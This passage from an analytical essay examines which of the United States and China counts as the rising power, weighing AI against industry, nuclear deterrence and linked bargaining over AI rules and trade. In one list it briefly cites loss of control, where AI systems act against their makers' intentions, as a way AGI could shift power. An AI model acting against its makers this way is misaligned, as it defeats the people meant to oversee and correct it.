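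China could also be the declining state that attacks. Copeland argues that in a world with only two great powers, even the second-ranked state may attack if it is declining, because its rival has no large allies to help it. Lind (2024) concludes in *Back to Bipolarity* that the world now has exactly two great powers. If Brands and Beckley are right that China is near its peak, China meets Copeland's condition too.

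Leaders can expect decline because of a rival's policy as well as slow growth. Copeland's later work, reviewed in Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*, treats leaders' expectations of keeping access to foreign markets and raw materials as central. An all-out American attempt to contain China economically could therefore push China towards conflict, even if its factories were still gaining on America's.

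### Wealth left over after costs

In a 2026 interview with Tufts Now, Michael Beckley defined a rising power more strictly, as a country whose economy and military are advancing much faster than the world average and which is quickly catching up with any country ahead of it. No country meets that definition today. Ageing populations and debt are slowing all the major powers, and newcomers have to compete with countries that industrialised long ago.

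In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Beckley proposed measuring a country's power by its resources minus the cost of producing them, feeding and policing its people, and defending its territory. Nobody publishes that figure, so Beckley used a rough substitute, GDP multiplied by GDP per person. If China's GDP is a fraction r of America's and its population is n times as large, its net resources by this measure are r²/n times America's.

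With n at about 4, China's fraction at market exchange rates fell from 0.76²/4 ≈ 14 per cent in 2021 to 0.64²/4 ≈ 10 per cent in 2024. At purchasing power parity it rose from 1.2²/4 = 36 per cent to 1.3²/4 ≈ 42 per cent. China remains well behind either way, but the measure does not show whether it is catching up. Because r is squared, the result is even more sensitive to the exchange rate than GDP is.

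Lynch and colleagues accept the general point and conclude from net indicators that a power transition may be less imminent than most people imagine. Lind is less reassured, because the Soviet Union competed with the United States for decades with an economy that peaked at about 44 per cent of America's, and other great powers competed with a quarter or a third of the leader's GDP. China can therefore be a formidable rival without catching up, whatever its net resources.

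Beckley's own account also gives some reason for doubt about the United States, which has trouble turning its advantages into what Beckley calls "mobilized hard assets on the ground". A country with plenty of surplus wealth may still be unable to build enough ships.

### Changes in the rate of growth

Charles Doran's power cycle theory compares each state with the whole system of leading states. In Doran's *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle*, a state rises when it grows faster than the system, because its share of total power then goes up. That share can't grow without limit, so its gains eventually get smaller, and later the share may fall even if the state's own growth never slows.

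Suppose three countries begin with 70, 28 and 2 per cent of world output and grow by 1, 5 and 10 per cent a year. The second country gains share as long as average world growth is below 5 per cent. Its yearly gains in share begin to shrink after about eight years, and its share peaks at about 50 per cent after 39 years. By then the third country has become large enough to raise average world growth to 5 per cent.

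Doran calls the points where the trend bends or reverses "critical points" and considers them the most dangerous moments. Governments plan their future role by extending the past trend, so a change in the trend shocks them. These points are also hard to recognize at the time, and Doran argues that nobody can predict them.

By this definition, both countries were rising between 2019 and 2024. According to Lynch and colleagues, the American share of world GDP grew from 23.9 to 26.3 per cent over that period, and the Chinese share from 15.9 to 16.9 per cent. But China's share had been higher in 2021, at about 18 per cent. China's cycle may have peaked then, or the later decline may only reflect a dip in the yuan. GDP is also just one of the actual and latent capabilities that Doran considers.

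The same limit applies to the American lead in AI. A country that already has most of the world's AI computing power has little left to gain, so any further rise in its share must soon slow.

### What a state could get without agreement

In bargaining models, a state's output and armed forces matter only insofar as they affect what it could get without an agreement. Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), conclude that parity has no special importance. A predictable shift in the expected outcome should affect a rising state's demands the same way whether it takes that state to 70, 100 or 130 per cent of its rival's capabilities.

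Overtaking a rival can raise a state's chance of prevailing by less than an equal gain made earlier. Suppose that chance equals the state's share of the two sides' combined capabilities. If the state goes from 60 to 70 per cent of its rival's capabilities, its chance rises by 3.7 percentage points, from 37.5 to 41.2 per cent. If it goes from 95 to 105 per cent, its chance rises by 2.5 points, from 48.7 to 51.2 per cent.

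Parity does matter more when a small advantage is usually decisive. If each side's chance of winning is instead proportional to the fifth power of its capabilities, a state that rises from 95 to 105 per cent of its rival's capabilities improves its chance by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 7.2 points for a rise from 60 to 70 per cent. This doesn't contradict Kim and Morrow, whose claim is about shifts in the expected outcome. But it means that no one can work out how much bargaining power China gained by overtaking the United States in some measure without knowing how decisive an advantage in that measure is.

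Kim and Morrow also doubt that grievances build up while a state rises. If everyone sees the shift coming, others should grant its demands bit by bit as it grows stronger, so it should have little resentment left when it reaches parity. Doran thinks adjustment is much less smooth in practice. Other states are reluctant to give a rising power the role its strength justifies, and the rising power may itself prefer to delay taking on more responsibility. A crisis then forces them to confront the gap between its strength and its role. Which view is right for China depends partly on whether its rivals have already conceded as much as its strength could win, which is hard to observe.

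Allies complicate all these comparisons. Kim and Morrow's statistical results show that a state's capabilities have to include support from its allies, and declining states tend to look for more allies. A challenger may therefore overtake its rival in domestic capabilities well before it overtakes the rival's coalition.

| Definition | What it compares | Who has been rising recently |
|---|---|---|
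| Power transition theory | Output, relative to the dominant state | China at purchasing power; the United States at market rates since 2021 |
| Mearsheimer | Armed forces, with wealth as their raw material | China, in its own region |
| Copeland | Military, economic and potential power separately | China in regional military strength and industry; perhaps the United States in potential power |
| Beckley | Economic and military advance, net of costs | Neither |
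| Doran | Share of the whole system | Both between 2019 and 2024; only the United States since 2021 |
| Bargaining models | What each could get without agreement | Depends on the dispute |

### Power over whom, and to do what

In *Power and International Relations*, David Baldwin gives a reason not to expect these definitions to agree. He treats power as a relationship in which one state gets another to do something it would not otherwise do. A state can gain such power over trade while losing it over military matters, or gain it in one region while losing it in another. Baldwin compares measuring a state's strength in general to asking whether a hand of cards is good without knowing whether the game is poker or bridge.

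These kinds of power also have no common unit, so any estimate of overall power is open to dispute. A buyer can compare a car with a haircut by price, but a government has no similar way to compare a lead in AI models with a lead in shipbuilding.

The label "rising state" makes sense once one names the dispute and the period. Bargaining models have always assumed this, since they begin with a particular good and describe how each side's prospects of getting it change between particular dates. Without those details, the label could apply to either country if China is rising in one respect and the United States in another, and a theory about how rising and declining states behave would seem to fit any outcome and so predict nothing.

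Mearsheimer would resist tying power so closely to results. If power meant getting one's way, it could be measured only after the event. Russia would then have to count as stronger than France in 1812 because it destroyed Napoleon's army, though bad weather, disease and Russian strategy had a lot to do with that result. Bargaining power avoids this problem because it is an estimate made beforehand, so France can be judged the likely winner even though it lost.

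The reply works only partly, because disputes affect one another. A government can threaten tariffs to get its way on technology, and some resources, above all money, are useful in almost any dispute. Naming the dispute also gives an analyst a lot of freedom, since one can usually find some dispute and some period in which either country is rising. To limit this freedom, the analyst should first say what would happen without an agreement, then look at which trends affect that outcome.

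### Three disputes

Without an agreement on rules for frontier AI, such as limits on how capable models may become or inspections of large data centres, each country would go on developing AI under its own rules. The United States has better models and far more computing power, and its advantage in computing power seems more likely to grow than to shrink over the next two or three years. Copeland's idea of potential power describes this position best, and a GDP comparison would leave out most of it.

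Yet a lead in AI may bring less bargaining power over rules than it appears to. If rules are meant to keep a dangerous capability out of use everywhere, China can defeat them by reaching that capability, even a few months after the United States. The size of the American lead would then matter less than whether China can reach the same level. Over ten years, electricity could also constrain American AI. Wu says inadequate power supplies hinder American data centres, and China is adding generating capacity much faster. The United States is probably the rising state on this issue until about the end of the decade, but it is unclear which state will be rising after that.

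Without an agreement on tariffs and export controls, each government would restrict what the other can buy and sell. China's growing industrial output makes its goods harder to replace, which suggests that it is the rising state. But China also depends on foreign buyers and on imported oil, food and some advanced technology, Beckley told Tufts Now. American exports of goods and services are only about 11 per cent of GDP, according to Lynch and colleagues, so a collapse in trade would reduce demand less for American products than for Chinese ones.

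Even the financial evidence is mixed. Wu notes that the dollar's share of the world's foreign currency reserves fell from over 70 per cent in the early 2000s to 56 per cent in 2025, but Lynch and colleagues report that the American share of private global financial markets rose from 53 per cent in 2018 to 58 per cent in 2024. The trend probably favours China in a dispute over factory goods and the United States in one over access to capital. For a general trade settlement, it is unclear which state is rising and which is declining.

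The United States and China could continue their present stand-off over Taiwan, which governs itself but which Beijing claims, or they could fight. Which state is rising therefore depends on how the likely outcome of a war near China's coast is changing, and most of the relevant trends have favoured China. China can concentrate its forces close to home, while Lynch and colleagues describe American forces as spread thin. *Is America in Decline and China Rising?* (Miami Herald, 2026), a column first published in the New York Times, questions whether an edge in AI models gives the United States a definite military advantage when China makes far more ships and drones. It adds that this year's war with Iran depleted American weapons stocks.

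In the contest over Taiwan, China has been rising by both Mearsheimer's definition and the bargaining definition. Beckley would point out that a long war would test China's dependence on imported oil and foreign markets. China could also stop being the rising state by the 2040s, when its workforce will be much smaller, or sooner if AI transforms American weapons production. On present evidence, China is the rising state over Taiwan for perhaps the next five years, but a government planning for twenty years could reasonably disagree.

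### When the dominant state is also rising

Theories of power shifts usually treat the strongest state as the declining one. In their account, it built the existing order and wants to keep it, while a weaker challenger grows. If the United States gains in AI, the strongest state would instead be the rising one, and so would have reason to wait.

That could make open war less likely. In the two-period game, war follows only if the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles. A chance that is already 60 per cent can't double, so the weaker side has too little to gain from fighting now.

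The protection gets thinner as the future gets longer. Suppose that after today's period the winner would also enjoy the good for F further periods of equal value. If the shift happens once, after the first period, the weaker state attacks when

q₂ > q₁(1 + F)/F,

where q₁ and q₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift. With F = 1 this is the doubling rule. With F = 4, a rise from 60 per cent to anything above 75 per cent is enough. Like the doubling rule, this formula assumes that the rising state keeps everything the two save by avoiding a later war.

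A dominant state that is rising also has particular trouble promising restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* identifies two reasons this would be true of the United States if AI gave it a decisive advantage. First, the gains from breaking a promise could outgrow any penalty the government had accepted for breaking it. Second, its intentions might change. American leaders may sincerely intend to use their power modestly today, but none has ever held that much power, so foreign governments have little basis for predicting what they would do with it.

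The United States has been a rising dominant power before. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American relative power jumped, and Chan observes that few people describe this shift as a source of international turmoil. But the Soviet Union was losing ground on nearly every measure then, whereas China is gaining industrial capacity that could affect a war over Taiwan before an American lead in AI does.

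## How AI and industry combine into bargaining power

Even in a single dispute, whether the United States or China is rising depends on how much AI counts relative to industry. A simple formula shows why. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not estimate either country's actual power.

### A weighted sum

Suppose that American bargaining power is a weighted average of the American share of the two countries' combined strength in AI and the American share of their combined industrial strength:

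US bargaining power = w × AI share + (1 − w) × industrial share.

The weight on AI, w, is the fraction of overall bargaining power that comes from AI. The rest comes from industry. China has whatever bargaining power the United States does not.

The United States begins with a 0.6 share of both AI and industry. A few years later, its AI share has risen to 0.8 and its industrial share has fallen to 0.4. Its bargaining power was 0.6 at the start, whatever the value of w, the weight on AI, and is now 0.4 + 0.4w. That is more than 0.6 only if w is above one half. If w is 0.7, American power has risen to 0.68, and if w is 0.3, it has fallen to 0.52. If the American government thinks w is above one half and the Chinese government thinks it is below, each could therefore believe that its own country is gaining power.

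The threshold is one half only because the gain and the loss are the same size. If the United States gains G in AI share and loses L in industrial share, it is the rising state when w exceeds L/(G + L). If it lost twice as much in industry as it gained in AI, w would have to be above two-thirds.

### When each side would choose to settle

The example can be extended to a third date, when the American AI share is still 0.8 and the American industrial share has fallen again, to 0.2. With w at 0.6, the United States rises over the short run and declines over the long run.

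| | First date | Second date | Third date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of AI | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| US share of industry | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| US bargaining power (w = 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| China's bargaining power | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Suppose any deal is permanent and reflects the balance of power on the day the two sides sign it, and each period of delay lowers each side's payoff by 0.01. The United States would do best to sign at the second date, when it would get 0.64 − 0.01 = 0.63. China would do best to wait until the third, when it would get 0.44 − 0.02 = 0.42. If China could not wait that long, it would rather sign at the first date for 0.40 than at the second for 0.35.

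But both governments must sign a settlement, and at the second date China can refuse and wait for better terms, although the United States wants to sign. Without an early deal, the dispute will last until the third date and leave the United States with 0.54 and China with 0.42. If both governments foresee this, they will see that they both gain by signing at the first date for any American share between 0.54 and 0.58. The United States should therefore accept less than the 0.60 that today's balance would give it, even though it is about to get stronger.

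A temporary peak in bargaining power is therefore worth little unless the stronger side can make its rival settle during the peak. China would accept 0.36 at the second date if it would lose more than 0.08 by holding out for another period, for example because export controls were doing serious damage. The United States could also use the peak to gain something lasting, such as technical standards that other countries would find expensive to abandon. An American administration that expected to leave office by the second date might ignore the third date and hold out for 0.64, which China would refuse.

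### How a lead in AI could become power

The value of w depends on how much a lead in AI changes what a country could get without an agreement, compared with a lead in factories and power stations. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS, a think tank in Washington, examines this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August, lists five mechanisms by which AGI could affect the balance between the two countries:

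- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions
- political effects that follow from the other changes

Only the mechanisms involving information and military capabilities fit neatly into the formula's AI term. Faster growth would count largely as industrial strength. Loss of control could weaken the country that built the AGI, so a larger AI share might sometimes mean less power. The political effects could help or hurt.

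CNAS also warns that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A government would have to apply it to specific, valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. In some cases, a government might not be able to convert AGI into power at all.

The argument for a w close to 1 is mainly about military capabilities. It centers on a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects several statements of this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive during very rapid progress, because AI systems could go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in that time. He expects the resulting military advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents.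 If he is right, China's factories would add little to its bargaining power.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds this idea into a formal model and contrasts it with nuclear deterrence. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I to launch, succeeds with probability π and, if it fails, brings retaliation that costs D. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

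V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

With I = 1 and D = 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worth launching for any prize above about 12, but one with a 10% chance is worth launching only for a prize above 910. The threat of retaliation therefore gives both sides a strong reason to hold back. The model includes no such threat in the AGI race because it assumes that the first country to control AGI will dominate its rival in every domain.

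### Fearon on nuclear weapons

James Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the basic bargaining model, rejects that assumption in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that secure nuclear forces would prevent a country with a lead in AI from conquering a nuclear-armed rival or coercing it very much. Secure nuclear forces limit a country with a much larger economy in the same way.

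Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on the relative size of its forces, and therefore on its population and economy. North Korea has a tiny economy, 7 per cent as many people as the United States and 2 per cent as many as China. It would once have needed a great power's protection, but its nuclear weapons now make it very dangerous to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads but hasn't been able to make North Korea stop developing its own.

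Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or some actual nuclear damage, and a side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. So how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as conventional strength.

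AI could undo this only by enabling a first strike that eliminated an enemy's nuclear weapons, or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon considers both unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at about the same time, and it could never test the whole plan. If there were 100 targets and the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, it would destroy them all only 37 per cent of the time. Even at 99.9 per cent per target, at least one would survive about one time in ten. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys, or by choosing its movements at random so that no AI could predict them.

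A missile shield also wouldn't stop nuclear bombs delivered by other means. Fearon suggests that a worried state could smuggle small devices into its rival's territory, much as criminals smuggle drugs, or hide weapons in the oceans. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence. To protect against hacking, states can disconnect their command systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now.

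Fearon thinks an early lead in military AI could help a state seize or hold marginal territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that once both sides had the technology, it would favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing ground. He also thinks the most important military effect may come from using AI to make a country's arms industry radically more productive.

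Fearon's argument is less about w than about how much AI and industry matter together. The formula can include this if a fraction k of the outcome depends on the weighted sum of AI and industry, and the rest depends on nuclear risk and how much each side cares. If a government's survival is at stake, k is close to zero. With k at 0.1, the American gain of 0.04 between the first and second dates shrinks to 0.004, which is too small to justify losing 0.01 by waiting. In a dispute over tariffs, k is close to 1, because neither government would plausibly risk nuclear war over them.

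### Replies to Fearon

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming a nuclear power has been physically possible but prohibitively expensive, and that AI could make it affordable. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so building missiles is the better investment. If AI cuts the leading country's cost per interceptor to $100,000, the advantage reverses. That country could put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit and track submarines with radar satellites, lasers and underwater drones. Its rival could build more silos and submarines, but each might cost more to build than to neutralise.

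That example requires a hundredfold fall in the cost of an interceptor. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall in military costs by the mid-2030s, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the tenfold fall would have to come from manufacturing and components, where Pimpale does expect large savings, partly because much of the price of a specialised component covers engineering and testing.

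Speed could be a bigger problem than cost for Fearon's argument, which relies on threatened states finding countermeasures. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that strategic defence systems generally take a very long time to modify. AI might find ways to defeat these systems faster than engineers could respond. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that better intelligence analysis could reveal the positions of warheads and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could attack command centres especially quickly.

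A country could therefore be vulnerable for a few years even if a good countermeasure existed. Fearon accepts that AI could temporarily make a first strike more likely to succeed, but doubts that many leaders would think a strike worth the risk. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, thinks that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than the facts, and a government that fears a first strike could attack its rival's AI programme.

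Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, make a different objection, which applies even if nuclear deterrence survives. A nuclear threat is credible only when the stakes justify the danger. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country that led in AGI could win proxy wars and other limited conflicts without threatening its rival's survival. If the United States lost the AGI race, it could still defend its territory but would be much less able to project force abroad.

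This objection is the most important one for bargaining between the United States and China, because the stakes in disputes over tariffs, chip exports and AI rules are far too low for nuclear threats to be credible. Fearon's argument applies better to Taiwan, which he lists among the places where strong interests on both sides could make nuclear war more likely.

### The slow spread of a new technology

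AI may take a long time to affect economic growth. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use. Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that a country's record of innovation is a misleading guide to its long-run growth, because growth also depends on how widely the country uses new technologies. According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), Ding bases this theory on the histories of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan.

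The theory also suggests what governments should invest in. A country that wants to invent the next technology might concentrate on its best researchers. Spreading a technology requires many ordinary engineers and close links between universities and companies, as Ding explained in an interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

Slow diffusion of AI can reverse the pattern in the three-date example. Suppose that a country's AI share affects its bargaining power one period later, while its industrial share counts immediately. If the American AI share was also 0.6 before the first date, American bargaining power now falls from 0.60 to 0.52, then partly recovers to 0.56. The second date becomes the worst time for the United States to settle instead of the best.

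The American economy shows some signs of such a lag. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, reports that investment in information-processing equipment and software grew by 16.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, while construction and manufacturing lagged. AI was already raising GDP, but partly through spending on data centres, which is little evidence that other industries were becoming more productive.

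It is unclear which country will spread AI through its economy faster. Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds it unclear that China has an advantage in diffusion, even though its government emphasizes it. But the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It* (August 2026) takes the view in its title. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) suggests that each country could lead in part of the field, with American companies providing the most advanced services and Chinese companies putting cheaper AI into machines and factories. In that case, no single number would describe a country's AI share.

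Ding told the senators that his testimony applied less to other ways AI could affect national security. A new cyber weapon does not have to spread through the whole economy before it affects a negotiation. The lag should therefore be longest in disputes that depend on overall economic strength.

### Dan Wang on power supply and factories

The writer Dan Wang argues for giving industry more weight. In a 2025 letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he doubts that AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage unless it does so immediately. Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely, just as other countries ended the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Wang urges the United States to build more power stations, revive manufacturing and get companies to use AI. Otherwise, he thinks, China might do better once computing power is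 no longer the main bottleneck.

Wang writes in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026) that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. China is building 39 nuclear power plants, while the United States is building none.

Wang used to think that these strengths gave China the better long-run position in AI, but in the same article he says he has shifted his views over the past year, mainly because the American lead in computing power keeps widening. He expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Chinese laboratories also have to worry about a government that has punished technology entrepreneurs before.

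If Wang is right about chips, China's advantage in electricity may do little for its AI before the second half of the 2030s. But the electricity can still power shipyards and steelworks, so it may add to China's bargaining power over Taiwan long before it adds any over frontier AI.

### When each gain depends on the other

AI runs on industrial products, but the weighted sum treats AI and industry as separate. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists chip factories, advanced lithography machines, electricity and skilled workers such as electricians among the constraints on the AI race. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* calls electricity "the significant binding constraint on AI progress". Wang points out that chips are the tighter constraint for China.

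Suppose that running one unit of AI takes one unit of chips and one of electricity. The United States has enough chips for 100 units but enough electricity for only 80, so it can run 80. China has enough electricity for 200 units but enough chips for only 15, so it can run 15. More power stations would let the United States run more AI, but not China. If China obtained chips for another 100 units, however, it could run 115, overtaking the United States without building any power stations. No fixed value of w can capture this, because the value of China's electricity depends on its supply of chips.

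Dependence can also change the outcome of the three-date example. When the AI and industrial trends were separate, American bargaining power at the third date was 0.56. If industrial decline left the United States short of electrical equipment, and its AI share fell back to 0.6, its bargaining power would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. If AI instead made American factories productive enough to keep the industrial share at 0.4, bargaining power would stay at 0.64.

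In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the think tank RAND, Sytsma (2026) models this kind of feedback between a leading economy and a follower. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But imitation and the spread of knowledge help the follower catch up.

Let β measure how strongly wider use improves AI, and ρ how strongly better AI encourages wider use. Let s and u be the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close by themselves. When hardware is plentiful, an early lead keeps growing if

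βρ > su.

If both gaps would close at a rate of 0.2 a year, su is 0.04. The lead grows if β and ρ are both 0.3, because their product, 0.09, is greater than su. If both are 0.1, their product is only 0.01, and the follower catches up. A hardware shortage initially slows the leader too, but it can become a barrier for the follower if the leader uses its higher income to expand faster.

About a fifth of Sytsma's simulations ended in convergence. In 39–62 per cent, depending on the length of the initial lead and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These figures are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma sampled. That range meant that a lead in AI quality directly accelerated its own growth in about five runs in eight, and such runs made up 96 per cent of those that reached the 100-fold gap. The model also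 assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, and it leaves out responses such as new alliances.

A gap that large would weaken Fearon's claim that economic size gives little leverage over a nuclear-armed state. If the leading country had 100 times its rival's income and put a tenth of it into hardware, it would spend ten times the rival's entire output each year. The rival's warheads might still deter an invasion, but the leading country might not need to invade. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines how a country could gain a decisive advantage this way, through growth alone, without aggression or breaking international norms.

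It is unclear which country would be the leader in Sytsma's model, which treats hardware as a single quantity that includes chips, data centres and energy. The United States leads in chips, while China leads in energy. China is also trying to use AI to speed up its industrial growth. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* describes a government plan to spread AI through the economy. The leadership wants growth to average at least 4.5 per cent a year through 2035 and hopes higher productivity will provide it.

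Because China has plenty of electricity and too few chips, its prospects in AI depend partly on trade policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip. *The Myth of the AI Race* warns that such sales could help Chinese companies apply AI to machines, factories and infrastructure. Beijing has limited the effect by pressing its laboratories to buy domestic chips, but each H200 that reaches China lets it use more of its spare electricity for AI.

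## When both sides can gain by waiting

In a dispute over a single good of fixed value, the United States and China cannot both gain by waiting. Their shares always add up to the whole, so one can gain only what the other loses, and delay itself does both some harm. Both governments may still refuse to settle on today's terms, for either of two reasons.

The United States and China may have several disputes, with each government growing stronger in the one it cares about most. Both can then be right to expect better terms later. Or they may disagree about which of them is gaining, so that each expects the same dispute to turn its way and at least one of them is wrong.

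To an outsider, governments with different priorities and governments with conflicting forecasts both appear to be stalling, but the remedies differ. Governments can trade concessions when their priorities differ, but when their forecasts conflict they need evidence that brings the forecasts together, or terms that do not depend on whose forecast is right.

### Two disputes with opposite trends

Suppose the two countries are negotiating over rules for frontier AI and over trade, and the United States could get a 0.6 share of each dispute today. Both governments expect the American share to rise to 0.8 on AI rules and fall to 0.4 on trade. Each side loses 0.05 for each dispute left open until then, or 0.1 if both stay open. The real trends are less clear, especially on trade, but these numbers illustrate the mechanism.

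If both disputes matter equally, settling them now at today's shares gives the United States 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and China 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Waiting leaves both worse off, with 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.1 for the United States and 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.7 for China.

The two countries may wait anyway if they negotiate the two disputes separately. The United States would block the AI deal because waiting raises its payoff there from 0.6 to 0.75. China would block the trade deal because waiting raises its payoff there from 0.4 to 0.55. Each cell of the table gives the American total first and the Chinese total second.

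| | China signs the trade deal | China blocks the trade deal |
|---|---|---|
| United States signs the AI deal | 1.20, 0.80 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| United States blocks the AI deal | 1.35, 0.55 | 1.10, 0.70 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets 0.15 more by blocking, and the same is true of China. But when both block, each ends up 0.10 worse off than if both had signed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The two governments can escape it by making each deal conditional on the other. Blocking one deal would then block both, so the United States would get 1.2 by signing and 1.1 by blocking, and China would get 0.8 by signing and 0.7 by blocking.

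The answer changes if each government cares twice as much about the dispute in which it is gaining. Settling now at today's shares is then worth 2 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 to the United States and 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2 to China. Waiting is worth 2 × 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.9 to the United States and 0.2 + 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.3 to China. Both governments therefore do better by waiting than by signing at today's shares, even if each deal is conditional on the other.

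With these shifts in power and losses from delay, both sides do better by waiting if each cares more than 1.5 times as much about the dispute where it is gaining power as about the other. If v is that ratio, each side gains 0.2v by waiting in the dispute it cares more about, but loses 0.2 in the other dispute and 0.1 from the delay.

### Trading concessions

Even when both governments are right to reject today's shares, they can do better than waiting by agreeing to a package deal, which settles several disputes together so that a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. If a package gives the United States 0.85 of the AI dispute and China 0.65 of the trade dispute, it is worth 2 × 0.85 + 0.35 = 2.05 to the United States and 0.15 + 2 × 0.65 = 1.45 to China. Each gets 0.15 more than it would by waiting.

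The package works because neither side loses anything on the dispute in which it gives way. By waiting, China would end up with 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 on AI rules and the United States with 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 on trade, and the package gives them the same amounts. Everything the two save by settling each dispute early goes to the government that values that dispute more.

They could do better still by exchanging more concessions. If the United States took the whole of the AI dispute and 0.1 of the trade dispute, it would get 2.1 and China would get 1.8. *Multi-Issue Bargaining and Linked Agendas* (2001), a study of trade negotiations, compares such exchanges to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, because negotiators gain by giving way on what they care about relatively little, much as countries gain from trade by specialising in what they produce relatively well. In the study's model,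 a package is fully efficient only if at least one side gets everything on the issue it prefers.

The gain can be large. Suppose two equally strong countries prefer different issues, and each values its preferred issue at 2 and the other at 1. Splitting both issues evenly in separate talks gives each country 1.5, while linked talks can give each its preferred issue, worth 2. Real disputes rarely divide this neatly. Rules for frontier AI affect the safety of both countries, so China is unlikely to let Washington set them alone in return for lower tariffs.

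The same model implies that a country should sometimes put an issue on the agenda even if it can only lose on that issue, because its rival may concede something on another issue in return. The exception is an issue on which the losses would be very large, because keeping the talks separate makes a refusal to settle that issue more credible.

The order of talks matters too. A country may prefer separate talks to a package if the issue it cares about most comes first, probably because its rival is in a hurry to get to the other one. Washington might therefore want to settle AI rules before trade, and Beijing might want the reverse, so they may argue over the agenda to get better terms.

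Governments have linked issues to mutual benefit before. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies, and its allies wanted it to import less oil. Putnam (1988) considers the resulting package the best example until then of a summit that left every government more satisfied. But in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) write that most of the highly publicised proposals for linking issues seemed to come from governments trying to extend their power on one issue to others. Threatening tariffs to win concessions on chips, for example, links two issues without making both sides better off.

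Money can take the place of a second dispute. In 2008 the World Trade Organization ruled against American cotton subsidies, which had hurt Brazilian exporters. The United States later agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year and kept the subsidies. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay use this case in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics* to illustrate a model in which two states bargain over a policy and a payment together. If the states can pay each other freely, they choose the policy with the largest joint benefit, and their relative power affects only who pays whom.

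In the version with shifting power, payments can compensate for a moderate shift without loss of efficiency. A larger shift requires a payment that one side cannot afford, so the two sides also have to distort the policy, and a very large shift leads to war. Payments and packages are therefore most useful when the two trends are moderate. Even then, both sides have to keep the bargain as their power changes.

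### Disagreement about how much AI counts

Conflicting forecasts can block a settlement even when there is only one dispute. For example, in the earlier weighted sum, suppose the United States' share of AI rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and its share of industry falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Both governments expect these changes and disagree only about w, the weight on AI.

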